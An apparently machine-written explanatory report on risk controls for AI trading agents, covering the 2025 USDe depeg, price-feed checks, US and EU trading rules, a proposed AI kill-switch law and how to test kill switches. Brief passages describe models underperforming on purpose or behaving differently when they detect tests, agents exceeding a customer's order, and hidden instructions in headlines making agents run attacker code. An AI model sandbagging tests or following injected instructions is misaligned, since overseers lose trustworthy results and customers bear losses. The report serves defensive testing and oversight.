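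USDe fell to $0.65 on Binance, according to 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility*. AMBCrypto reported that it fell by only about 5% on Bybit and 0.8% on Kraken. Binance valued customers' USDe with an index that gave too much weight to its own order books, according to rival exchange MEXC's account of Binance's later review. Binance closed the positions of customers whose collateral appeared to have lost its value.

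The median of the three lows ($0.65, $0.95 and $0.992) is $0.95, while the average is about $0.86. A customer's 10,000 USDe would be worth $9,500 at the median, compared with $6,500 at Binance's low. This is only an illustration, because the lows may not have occurred at the same moment.

Binance paid affected customers $283 million within days, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). Binance also added USDe's redemption price (the amount the issuer pays for returned tokens) to the index and set a soft floor on the index price.

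How much harm the index did is still in dispute. Binance said the wider market reached its low at about 21:20 UTC, before USDe's severe fall began after 21:36. According to cryptonewz (2026), Binance also said that about 75% of the day's forced closures had happened by then. If those figures are right, the index did not start the crash, but it could have contributed to some of the remaining closures. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* quotes investor Haseeb Qureshi, who blamed a badly built price feed. He added that failing connections and blocked withdrawals had stopped professional traders from moving funds, which normally helps close such a price gap.

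A median would not have helped if most of its feeds had copied Binance's price. Five feeds that all take their data from one exchange count as one source, as do five reprints of the same text. Market conditions can also cause faults to coincide. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) argues that feed errors are more likely in a volatile market, when networks are congested and manipulation is more profitable.

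Another check compares an asset's price with the price of something that should be worth nearly the same. WBETH, a token whose price normally follows that of ether, fell to about $431 on Binance while ether itself never fell below $3,435, according to 1Token. Rejecting any WBETH price more than 10% from its expected value in ether would have caught this, even without a second WBETH feed.

### Old prices and missing feeds

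A median is also misleading if the prices are out of date. The right age limit for a price depends on when its feed updates. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) lists the settings of Chainlink, a network that supplies prices to programs on blockchains. Its ether feed updated at least once an hour, or sooner if the price moved by 0.5%. Its feed for the digital dollar USDC updated at least once a day, or sooner if the price moved by 0.25%. On 10 October 2025, the ether feed updated 122 times and the USDC feed three times.

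A price that is eight hours old can be normal for USDC and a sign of failure for ether. The software should measure age from the time the source recorded the price, because an old price can arrive in a new message. A broken feed may also keep sending the same price with the current time, which passes an age check. Comparing the feed's price movements with those of other feeds can reveal this.

After the software removes old prices, too few feeds may remain. If only two are left, their median is their average, so one faulty price can move it far. For example, the median of $0.65 and $0.992 is about $0.82. The software should require at least three current feeds, and should block trades that increase a position if their prices are far apart.

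### Checking AI-written analysis

Errors in AI-written market analysis can lead to bad trades. Suppose an AI system writes that a manufacturer's revenue rose 12% to $560 million, and that a new $90 million contract will raise its profit margin next year. The revenue figures, the contract and the margin forecast each need a different check.

| Statement | Type | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $560 million | Reported fact | Find the figure in the company's filing, for the same period and in the same currency |
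| Revenue rose 12% | Calculation | Find the previous year's $500 million and repeat the calculation |
| The contract is worth $90 million | Reported fact | Find the company's filing or the customer's announcement |
| The profit margin will rise | Inference | List the facts and assumptions behind it, and label it as a forecast |

The AI system can cite a real filing for a number that the filing does not contain, so a link to the filing is not enough. US companies tag the main figures in their financial statements in a machine-readable format, so an ordinary program can compare many of the numbers without a language model. No filing can confirm the margin forecast, so readers should see at once that it is the system's own conclusion.

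Several citations may also trace back to the same source. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. Although all of the answers had passed an automatic check of the final answer, 33% cited several links that traced back to the same original source.

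Zhao and colleagues propose a series of checks that also suits market analysis. The first checks are whether an answer's main claim cites a relevant document, whether it cites at least two sources, and whether those sources have separate origins. If the sources agree, the answer must not claim more than they support. If they disagree, it must acknowledge the disagreement, attribute each version to its source and weigh the sources by authority, date and consistency. A small model they trained to apply these checks gave the right overall grade 84% of the time, which is accurate enough to pick out analysis for a person to review, but not to approve a trade. The checks also measure how well the sources support an answer, not whether it is true.

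Reading the sources more closely resolves some conflicts. A news article might value the manufacturer's contract at $90 million while the filing gives $60 million, because the article includes a $30 million extension that the customer has not yet ordered. The analysis should then give both figures and explain the difference.

If the sources really do conflict, a filing is usually the better source for what the company reported, but a recent article may be better for later events. When neither source is clearly better, the analysis should show both versions instead of averaging them. A program that trades on the analysis can use whichever version supports the smaller trade, and make no trade if one version supports buying and the other selling.

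## What the rules require and who bears the loss

Most of the financial rules that apply to trading agents were written before the agents existed. These rules bind the brokers and trading firms that send orders to an exchange, regardless of what produced the orders. They put few duties on the company that makes the AI model, and they generally don't entitle customers to a refund when their agent makes a bad trade.

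### The US rule on market access

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers with market access. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* defines market access as the ability to trade on an exchange as a member, or on an alternative trading system (a venue that the SEC regulates as a broker instead of an exchange) as a subscriber. Retail customers and their agents do not have market access in this sense, so the rule's duties fall on the broker whose membership carries their orders to the exchange.

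That broker has to block orders that exceed its credit limits or appear to be mistakes. SEC staff guidance from 2014 also lists regulatory controls. The broker must block orders in securities a customer may not trade, restrict its trading technology to authorised people and make sure surveillance staff see completed trades immediately.

These controls must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker can hand some regulatory checks to a client by contract, but only if the client is also a broker, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*. A retail customer or an AI company could not take them over. The broker may use another company's software for its checks if it does its own investigation of the software and keeps exclusive control. FINRA's *Market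 Access Rule* describes firms that fell short of this because they let a trading venue set their limits or did not understand how their vendors' controls worked.

The rule leaves the size of the limits to the broker. It doesn't require a kill switch by name or a separate limit for each AI agent, so a broker can probably comply while letting an agent spend everything in its account.

### What RTS 6 requires in the EU and UK

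The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, is more specific. It applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and UK firms operate under similar rules.

| Article | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| 4 | Remain fully responsible for trading software that it buys or outsources |
| 12 | Be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, on any or all venues |
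| 14 | Have a policy for using the kill function and a plan for open orders and positions |
| 15 | Block orders that break its limits on price, value, volume or number of messages |
| 16 | Monitor its algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| 20 | Run its own checks on orders from clients with direct electronic access |

Article 12 covers clients' orders as well as the firm's own. In its published answers on the article, ESMA adds that a single decision should be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them.

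Strictly, Article 12 covers only cancelling orders. Article 14 requires firms to be able to shut down the algorithm without disrupting the market. A firm needs both abilities to stop an agent that would otherwise resend its cancelled orders.

Article 16 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team to monitor it. It allows five seconds for an alert. At the average rate of Knight Capital's losses in 2012, a firm would lose about $850,000 in that time. The article requires staff to respond in a timely manner but sets no deadline. Fast alerts are not enough if staff do not escalate them, as happened with hundreds of alerts at Citigroup in 2022.

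A client with direct electronic access sends orders to a venue under the firm's trading code. The firm's checks on these orders must be separate from the client's, and only the firm may change the limits. If clients use another company's trading software, the firm must ensure it includes equivalent pre-trade checks. The open-source agents that Wang and Saxena examined would probably fail this test, since none of them enforces a position limit outside the model.

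### When an AI system counts as algorithmic trading

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) interprets these rules for national regulators. ESMA considers trading algorithmic if a computer determines any feature of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price, in what quantity, or how to manage it afterwards. Software that only routes orders to a venue does not count.

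Suppose an AI system reports that the $50 manufacturer has won a contract, and a trader then chooses the number of shares and the price and places the order by hand. That trading is not algorithmic. It would be algorithmic if the system proposed 100 shares at $50.20 and the trader only clicked "approve". The trader's approval might prevent a mistake, but the firm would still have to follow the rules on algorithmic trading.

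Neither RTS 6 nor the EU law behind it, MiFID II, mentions AI specifically. ESMA recommends that firms cover their use of AI in the annual self-assessment that RTS 6 already requires. It also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The law firm CMS points out in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many AI tools may not be explainable. A firm that uses a language model could record its inputs, outputs and version, but these records would not explain why the model produced a particular output.

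A firm that rents a model from a supplier remains "fully and solely responsible" for following the rules, and ESMA expects it to be able to suspend the trading without the supplier's consent. This is easy if the firm's own gateway can block the orders. ESMA also expects the firm to have access to the supplier's test records, which may be harder for a small firm that uses a general-purpose model to get.

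Unlike RTS 6, the briefing is not binding, and national regulators do not have to explain departures from it. CMS advises firms to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets strict duties for high-risk uses and requires disclosure for some others. Algorithmic trading is not on the high-risk list, according to ESMA. The financial uses on the list are credit scoring and the assessment and pricing of risk in life and health insurance.

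A trading system that interacts directly with people may still have to meet the Act's disclosure rules, which ensure that people know they are dealing with AI. A retail agent that chats with customers could be covered, but a pricing model that only sends numbers to other software would not be. The disclosure rules do not require order limits or a kill switch.

This could change because the EU reviews the high-risk list every year. The Act also takes effect in stages, so firms have to check which duties already apply.

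### A mistaken trade by an outside agent

Suppose a customer puts $10,000 into a separate brokerage account, connects an outside agent and asks it to buy 20 of the manufacturer's shares. The agent buys 200, which uses all the money. The price then falls by 10%, and the customer loses $1,000 instead of $100.

In the EU, this is algorithmic trading because the agent chose the quantity. Neither the customer nor the AI company is likely to be an investment firm. ESMA's briefing makes the firm that executes an order responsible when another market participant's algorithm generated it. When only one party is an investment firm, the briefing assigns the duties to that party. Both statements suggest that the broker is responsible. But CMS finds it unclear how this would work in practice and suggests that ESMA may have meant only outsourced trading. If the retail broker passes its orders to another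 firm for execution, that firm could have duties for an agent it knows nothing about.

In the US, Rule 15c3-5 requires the broker with market access to check an order whether or not an algorithm placed it.

The firm also controls the kill switch. Article 12 requires an EU firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel its clients' orders, but it doesn't require the firm to give clients a kill switch of their own. No rule described here requires the AI company to have one either. Whether a customer can stop the agent therefore depends mostly on what the broker offers.

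None of these duties would have prevented the mistake. The account had enough money, the price was normal and 200 shares is a small order, so the trade would have passed the broker's checks. Every firm involved could have followed the rules, and the customer would still have lost an extra $900.

Finder compared what five platforms' disclosures say about such losses.

| Product | What the disclosures say |
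|---|---|
| Robinhood's agentic accounts | The customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades |
| Public's agents | The customer alone must judge whether a strategy is suitable and verify the instructions |
| SoFi's Composer | The customer makes the ultimate decision on every trade |
| Coinbase for Agents | The customer takes full responsibility for their trading |
| Coinbase Advisor | The same, although Coinbase has registered this product as an investment adviser |
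| Webull's connection for outside agents | Webull accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions |

Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. In the example, they would see that the customer asked for 20 shares, but under Robinhood's disclosures the customer would still bear the loss.

The customer would have a better case if the broker's controls had failed. If the customer had set a limit of $1,000 per order and the broker still accepted the $10,000 order, the loss would be partly due to the broker's software, so customers should keep a record of any limits they set. The customer may also have a better case against a registered adviser, because an adviser has a duty to act in its client's interest, and a broker that only carries out an outside agent's orders may not have the same duty.

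US investor insurance does not cover the loss either. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) protects customers when a brokerage firm fails and their assets are missing, up to $500,000 each, including at most $250,000 for cash. It does not cover a fall in the value of shares or a claim over bad advice, according to Finder.

### What FINRA and the SEC have said

FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), covers AI agents at brokerage firms. The risks it lists include agents that act without human approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give them, and reasoning that is hard to trace afterwards. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to require human oversight, and how to record and restrict its actions.

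These are suggestions, but FINRA's existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology, and a firm must still have a reasonable system of supervision. Ruppert states that FINRA's later observations on agents create no new requirements. FINRA's guidance covers AI that firms use in their own business and does not settle how much supervision a broker owes when customers use their own agents.

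Seven House Democrats put that question to the SEC on 23 June 2026. In a letter with 13 questions (Foster and Sherman, 2026), they asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes any of the broker's obligations, when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and what liability developers bear. They also asked whether the SEC had required safeguards such as order-size limits, transaction logs and a dispute process, and about herding and the risk that agents act on manipulated information or social-media rumours.

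The letter asked for answers by 31 July. The blogger elmerdata.ai had found no public response by 13 August (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026), and Finder's review reported none either.

### Would the AI Kill Switch Act reach trading agents?

Two members of the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require some AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. Ted Lieu's office quotes Lieu naming "executing financial transactions" among the things AI now does. Under the draft text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), a company would have to meet three conditions:

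- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers the technology to others, for example through an online service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill would therefore cover the largest AI companies, whose models many trading agents use. It would probably not cover a start-up that builds an agent on one of those models. It would cover a broker with its own built-in agent only if the broker earned $500 million a year from the technology. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year, so coverage could change.

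The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop its model, end users' access and suspend a single account that risks causing a serious incident or breaking the law. Suspending one account could stop one trading agent from making new decisions. But the AI company has no control over orders that have already reached the broker, and the bill doesn't mention them. The company also couldn't stop a customer from running a downloaded model on their own computer.

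The government could order a company to act only after a "covered incident". One type is unintended conduct by the AI that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Knight's $460 million loss would have met that threshold if an AI system had caused it, but Citigroup's $48 million loss would not have. The 400 investors in Wang and Saxena's simulated headline crash lost about $624,000 in total, so about 64,000 investors would have to lose the same average amount to reach $100 million.

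Another type of incident, a "loss-of-control scenario", has no minimum loss. It includes cases where an AI system disobeys its operator in a "high-stakes context", a term the bill does not define. An agent that ignored a large investor's instructions might qualify.

Even then, an order would probably come too late to limit trading losses. Knight lost its money in 45 minutes, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The AI company could act sooner with its own switch.

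Shutting down a widely used model would also affect agents that were working properly. The bill tells the department to consider measures such as moving users to an earlier version of the model. This has its own risk for trading agents, because different models can trade differently on the same information.

The bill has not become law. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* tracks it as H.R. 9917 and listed it as in committee in late August. Ted Lieu said on 6 August that Congress needed to pass it this year (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button" for AI systems, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

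### Existing rules or new ones

SEC Chairman Atkins (2026) thinks existing principles can handle AI. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he calls it a mistake to treat AI as a break with history that needs an entirely new regulatory regime. Firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy, and the SEC will not dictate which models they use. Atkins argues that rules tied to today's technology would become outdated.

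Rule 15c3-5 is good evidence for this view. The SEC wrote it long before language models could trade, and its checks work unchanged on an agent's order. RTS 6 also still works well, except that a model's decisions are difficult to explain. Atkins does not rule out new rules, and cites with approval how the SEC handled electronic trading in the 1990s, when it gave case-by-case permissions for several years and then wrote a rule for the new venues.

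Foster and Sherman argue that outside agents don't fit this framework well. Brokers say that the agent is someone else's tool and that they do not supervise it, while AI developers operate largely outside securities law. It is unclear how the principle that firms answer for the tools they deploy applies when the customer deploys the tool. Atkins did not address this case in his remarks, which appeared in early May, a few weeks before Robinhood opened accounts to outside agents.

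The letter also raises the issue of herding, which existing rules do little to prevent because they mostly apply to one firm at a time. Breeden's question about market-wide guardrails concerns the same problem.

The case for new rules is therefore strongest for outside agents and for many agents acting together, and weaker for firms that run their own agents. A narrow rule could require any broker that accepts outside agents to offer a spending limit that the broker itself enforces, a stop that also cancels open orders, and a record of what the agent did. Coinbase already offers such a spending limit, so the cost should be manageable.

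Making brokers pay for agents' mistakes would go much further. It would give them a reason to build better limits, but they could also respond by refusing outside agents, as Schwab and JPMorgan already do. Some customers would then give agents their passwords instead, which is riskier.

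## Testing the controls before relying on them

A description of a trading system can include a control that the software lacks or never runs. A firm has to trigger a control to find out whether it works.

### Controls missing from the code

Wang and Saxena reviewed published trading agents, starting with 127 papers and keeping the 15 that described a complete agent. They gave each design separate ratings for the early warning, fast reaction, loss limitation and recovery it would provide in a market shock. Of the 60 ratings, 39 gave no credit and none gave full credit. No paper described a halt that works without calling the model. TradingAgents' risk team can override a trade, for example, but only after its models have debated.

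Wang and Saxena also had the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 inspect each of the seven official code releases three times, and separately searched for code that places orders or enforces limits. None of the releases enforces a loss or position limit outside the trading model, and several contain less protection than a reader might expect.

| System | Control | What the released code does |
|---|---|---|
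| QuantAgent | A risk agent and a stop-loss, both described in the paper | Contains neither |
| FinAgent | A stop-loss inside one trading strategy | Never calls that strategy |
| TradingAgents | A stop-loss price | Has the model write the price in its report, but doesn't enforce it |
| FinMem | A mode that takes less risk after losses | Leaves the mode inactive |
| ContestTrade | A contest that ranks agents lower if they perform badly | Leaves the contest inactive |

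These are research prototypes that cannot send orders, so none of them could have lost money through a missing limit. A private, running version of a design may also have controls that its paper doesn't describe. The gaps matter to anyone who connects the code to a brokerage account and assumes it includes the paper's safeguards.

After reading the code, a buyer should test the controls. A search for "stop-loss" would find the one in FinAgent, but only a test that should trigger it would reveal that nothing happens. The buyer should also test what else the software can do. ContestTrade and FinRobot run code written by the model directly on the operator's computer, so hidden instructions in a headline could cause an attacker's code to run there. If the account's limits are in a file on the same computer, that code might be able to change them.

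### What each stage of testing can prove

| Stage | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of single rules | Each limit accepts and refuses the right orders | Whether every order goes through the limit |
| Conformance test with the exchange | The firm and the exchange understand each other's messages | Whether the orders make sense |
| Replay of past crashes and hoaxes | The halt or source check responds to those events | How the market would have reacted to the agent's own orders |
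| Simulated stress | The controls hold under heavy traffic and falling prices | Whether the simulation resembles a real crisis |
| Trading without real orders | The agent behaves as expected on live data | Whether real orders fill and cancel properly |
| Small live deployment | The whole path works with real money | Whether it works at full size or in a crisis |
| Regular drills | The stop still works after months of use | Faults that the drills do not include |

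Tests of single rules don't involve a model, so a computer can run thousands of them whenever someone changes the software. They should include values on both sides of each limit. In the $100,000 account used earlier, an order for 200 shares at $50 is exactly at the $10,000 value cap and should pass, while one for 201 shares should fail. A price of $51 should pass the 2% band, but $51.01 should not. The firm should also test an order with no price, an order with a price of −1, and a second order submitted while the first is still unfilled.

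In a replay, recorded prices do not move when the agent sells, so an agent replaying the crash of May 2010 could sell any number of shares without making the fall worse. Testing that effect requires a simulated market. Replays should also include calm days, because a halt that triggers in every crash may also trigger falsely, as one did up to 2.4 times an hour in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

In a simulated trading test, the agent receives live prices and news, but the software records its orders instead of sending them. This is useful for measuring how often the agent trades and how often its orders hit the limits, but it doesn't test a kill switch well because there are no orders at an exchange to cancel.

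The first live orders can be very small. If the agent buys one $50 share of the manufacturer and places a second buy order priced too low to fill, the firm can check for about $50 that the broker reports the purchase correctly and that the switch cancels the other order. All of these results apply only to the version the firm tested. A server still running old code, like the one Knight's technician missed, needs its own check.

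### Why a profitable backtest does not test a stop

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past prices to estimate how much it would have earned. Suppose an agent earns 20% over 250 trading days in a backtest, and its worst daily loss is $1,800. The account's daily loss limit is $3,000, so it never triggers. Deleting the limit from the program would not change the profit in the backtest.

The firm can turn off the stop and run the backtest again. If the result is the same, the backtest contains no evidence about the stop.

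Suppose instead that losses exceeded $3,000 on a few days and the backtest stopped trading on each of them. The result would help the firm judge whether $3,000 is a sensible threshold, but not whether the control would stop live trading. A backtest usually stops by adding no more trades to a list. It has no open orders, no cancellations that arrive too late and no second copy of the agent that keeps trading.

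A strategy designed to lose money is more useful for testing the controls. The faulty agent described earlier, which repeatedly bought at $51 and sold at $49, lost $3,080 in eight rounds. If a simple program sends the same orders through the real order gateway to a simulated exchange, the daily loss limit should block its ninth purchase.

### A kill-switch drill

The drill can run on a copy of the firm's system connected to a simulated exchange. A simple program that sends ten orders a minute should replace the language model, because the model might happen to place no orders during the drill, which would make a broken switch look effective.

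Suppose the test account holds 300 of the manufacturer's shares and has three open orders, each to buy 50 more at $49.90. The team then introduces one fault at a time.

| Fault | What the team does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lost network | Cuts the link to the exchange for two minutes | The exchange cancels the open orders, and the gateway discards any orders that it was waiting to send |
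| Crashed risk service | Ends the program that checks orders | The gateway refuses every order that nobody can check |
| Slow cancellations | Triggers the switch and makes the exchange wait 20 seconds before it cancels | The gateway blocks new orders first, then records any that fill during the wait |
| Stale prices | Freezes the price feed at $50 while the market falls to $45 | The halt starts once the price is 30 seconds old |

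The lost-network drill has to continue after the link returns, because a gateway that stored orders during the two-minute outage could send them all at once, at prices that are no longer sensible. A harder version of the stale-price drill keeps sending the $50 price with a current timestamp, an error that only a comparison with another feed would catch.

The team should measure three things, using the simulated exchange's clock and records:

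- The time to the last accepted order runs from the start of the fault, or from the stop command in a manual stop, until the exchange accepts its last new order.
- The number of orders left open is the count at the exchange once the time allowed for cancellation has passed.
- The position error is the difference between the shares in the firm's records and the shares in the account.

The pass criteria have to be written before the drill. For the slow-cancellation drill, they might require that the exchange accept no new orders more than one second after the command, no orders remain open after 30 seconds, and the position error be zero after 60 seconds. For stale prices, the first deadline would be when the price is 31 seconds old, because the halt cannot start until it is 30 seconds old.

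Now suppose the switch blocks new orders in 0.4 seconds and the exchange confirms the cancellations after 20 seconds. Two of the three orders filled during the wait, so the account holds 400 shares. The firm's software had marked all three as cancelled and still shows 300. The drill meets the first two criteria but fails because the position error is 100 shares, worth about $5,000. Without written criteria, the team might have called the drill a success because the agent stopped quickly.

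The criteria should also define when a drill doesn't count, such as when the simulated exchange crashes. Otherwise a team could discard failures by blaming the test equipment.

Some drills should test people as well as software. The team can send an alert without warning, including at night, and measure how long someone with authority takes to order the stop. Afterwards, the team can start a second copy of the agent with the old credential to check that the block still applies.

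A retail customer can run a small version of this test in a few minutes. The customer asks the agent to place an order to buy one share well below the market price, disconnects the agent, and checks in the broker's app whether the order is still open. If it is, the customer knows to cancel open orders separately in an emergency.

### What 30 clean drills prove

A switch that passes every drill may still fail sometimes. If it fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* clean drills in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

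(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Clean drills in a row | Upper bound from 3/*n* | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.1% | 5.0% |
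| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A kill switch that fails about 10% of the time still has about a 4% chance of passing 30 drills in a row, so 30 clean drills cannot confidently rule out a failure rate that high. The actual rate may be lower, but if it were 10% and the firm needed the switch on five separate occasions, the chance of at least one failure would be 41%.

The number of clean runs required also depends on the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers agents that learn by trial and error, calculates that about 45 are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, it takes 59.

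One failure in 30 drills raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 15%. Firms usually repair the switch after a failure, but the repaired switch is a different system, so its count of clean drills restarts at zero. A firm that repairs the fault, runs one more clean drill and reports "30 successes out of 31" is mixing results from two systems.

A difficult drill can provide far more evidence than an easy one. Kaur compares tests by how differently safe and unsafe systems perform on them. If a faulty switch fails a drill 90% of the time and a sound one fails 10% of the time, a pass is nine times as likely with a sound switch. If an unsafe system fails an easy test once in 1,000 tries and a safe system fails it once in 2,000, Kaur calculates that about 4,400 clean runs would be needed to provide the same evidence. This is a good reason to run the drill with 40 open orders in a falling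 market instead of one order on a quiet afternoon.

### Why identical drills are weak evidence

The formula assumes that drills are independent. Suppose a team runs the same drill 30 times, cutting the same cable at noon with one open order. If the switch fails only when more than 20 orders are open, it will pass every drill, and repeating the drill more times would not reveal the fault. The team has good evidence only about the situation it tested.

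*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found a similar problem in the test results that AI companies publish. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, which cannot be counted as the same number of independent trials. Readers can also learn little from a reported failure rate of 0% unless they know the number of trials and whether the figure was rounded.

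The team can randomly choose the fault, time of day, number of open orders and price movement for each drill. The 3/*n* bound then applies to the range of situations the team draws from, but not to faults the team didn't include.

The results of the drills give some idea of how much they have missed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets an upper bound on the chance of meeting a type of failure that has not appeared before. The number of failure types that have occurred exactly once is useful here. If 40 varied drills produce six such types, a standard estimate puts the chance that the next drill reveals a new type at about 6 in 40, or 15%. Testing should therefore continue if many types have occurred only once, even if the team has fixed each of them.

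Separate controls may not be independent. If an agent's loss limit and its kill switch each fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail together 1% of the time. If both depend on the same price feed and fail exactly when it does, they fail together 10% of the time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example of such a hidden common cause. Testing each control on its own would not expose the problem, but a drill that disables the shared feed would.

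Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show that how much a clean test record proves depends on whether the AI agent keeps its progress after a failure. They consider an agent that must complete four dangerous steps in order and that failed all ten test attempts at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support a claim that the risk is at most 1% over 169 further attempts, but if it keeps its progress, they support that claim for only ten. A trading agent that retries refused orders usually keeps its progress, because the orders that got through stay in the account. Tests should therefore include long series of retries as well as single bad orders.

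### Scoring a source check

A source check that blocked every report would stop all false news, so the share of false reports a check stops means little by itself. Wang and Saxena recommend setting a fixed rate at which a defence may wrongly block true reports, then measuring how many attacks still succeed.

In an invented example, a firm tests two checks on 100 false reports and 400 true ones. One check searches for a second, independent source. The other asks a language model whether the wording seems suspicious. The firm can make each check stricter or looser.

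| Check and setting | False reports stopped | True reports blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, strict | 95 of 100 | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Wording, loose | 30 of 100 | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Second source, strict | 90 of 100 | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Second source, loose | 72 of 100 | 20 of 400 (5%) |

At the same 5% rate of wrongly blocked reports, searching for a second source stops 72% of false reports, while the wording check stops 30%. The strict wording check has the best result if the firm looks only at false reports and ignores how many reports are wrongly blocked.

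Whether 5% is acceptable depends on how common false reports are. In the earlier example of 300 shares, selling on a false report cost $780, and waiting on a true one cost $975. The table applies the second-source check to 100 reports from each of two feeds, assuming the agent would otherwise sell on every report.

| | Social-media feed | News-agency feed |
|---|---|---|
| False reports in 100 | 20 | 1 |
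| Saved by stopping 72% of false reports | $11,232 | $562 |
| Lost by blocking 5% of true reports | $3,900 | $4,826 |
| Net result | $7,332 gained | $4,264 lost |

At these costs, the check is worthwhile if more than about 8% of the reports are false. The strict setting would lose money even on the social-media feed, because blocking a quarter of the true reports costs $19,500 and blocking 90% of the false ones saves only $14,040.

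The choice of test reports can distort the score. The false reports should be newly written, because a model may remember famous hoaxes. The true reports should include urgent breaking news, because routine company announcements are too easy to avoid blocking. The firm should also choose the threshold on one set of reports and score it on another, since a threshold that suits one set may do worse on the next. With only 100 false reports, a score of 72% is compatible with an underlying rate of about 62% to 80%.

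A test that measures trades instead of blocked reports needs to cover different account states. In Wang and Saxena's benchmark, an invented set of technical indicators changed the order in 91% of runs when the agent was about to hold, but in only 12% when it was about to buy. A firm that tested only agents about to buy would badly underestimate the danger.

### Models that behave differently in tests

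Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If a model switches to the same cautious behaviour whenever it infers it is being tested, every result reflects that behaviour, and more tests of the same kind reveal little about what it does otherwise.

A model can also behave differently without such a strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in Wang and Saxena's tests when a label marked the false news as hostile. A trading test can contain subtler clues, such as an invented company, a past date or an account with exactly $100,000.

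Trading without real orders removes many of the clues that an agent is being tested, provided it gets live data and the same prompt and tools as it would with real money. The firm can then compare the agent's decisions in this simulated trading with those in the small live deployment. If the agent sold after 5% of headlines in the simulation and 20% in live trading under similar conditions, the earlier tests are a poor guide to its live behavior. But a comparison over a few hundred decisions will not detect a rare difference.

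Limits and switches outside the model avoid this problem because they work the same way whether or not the model detects a test. The drills that replace the model with a simple program therefore remain valid even if nobody trusts the model's test results.

### What the EU and UK rules require

The European Commission's RTS 6 already requires many of these tests from investment firms that trade by algorithm.

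| Article | Testing duty |
|---|---|
| 5 | Test before deployment and before substantial updates that the algorithm behaves as intended, works in stressed markets and can switch off when necessary |
| 6 | Run conformance tests with the trading venue or the firm that provides access to it |
| 7 | Keep the test system separate from live trading |
| 8 | Set limits on orders, positions, instruments and venues before the algorithm goes live |
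| 10 | Test each year with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months |
| 14 | Test the plans for disruptions each year |
| 16 | Periodically test that staff can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours |

The annual stress test also covers the kill function, so a firm has to know that its switch works when its systems are busy. But doubling past volume may not match a runaway program like Knight's, so a firm should also test with the most orders its software could send in a loop.

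RTS 6 exempts algorithms that only make investment decisions from these tests if people execute the resulting orders manually. A language model that only suggests trades could fall under this exemption, but the firm would still have good reason to test the model's sources.

The FCA's August 2025 review shows how ten firms that trade with their own money applied these rules in the UK. Most did the required conformance tests, and some did many more than the exchange asked for. Firms introduced algorithms slowly and examined small pilot trades closely. They often reviewed an established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one when taking it into a new market.

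The simulations varied more. Firms used invented scenarios, past periods of stress, or both. The better firms quickly added each new market crisis to their test data. Other firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few scenarios, and some firms had no formal written testing policy. Firms that used another company's algorithm relied on that company's simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the algorithm had been developed. A broker or fund that rents an AI agent could easily be in the same position.

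Testing practices also differed across the EU, so ESMA (2026) covered them in its February briefing. ESMA expects firms to test their pre-trade checks at least before deployment, after a major change to the software that contains them, and after an incident or market change that might make them ineffective. It also considers it good practice to test them after every change to a limit.

### When a change calls for new tests

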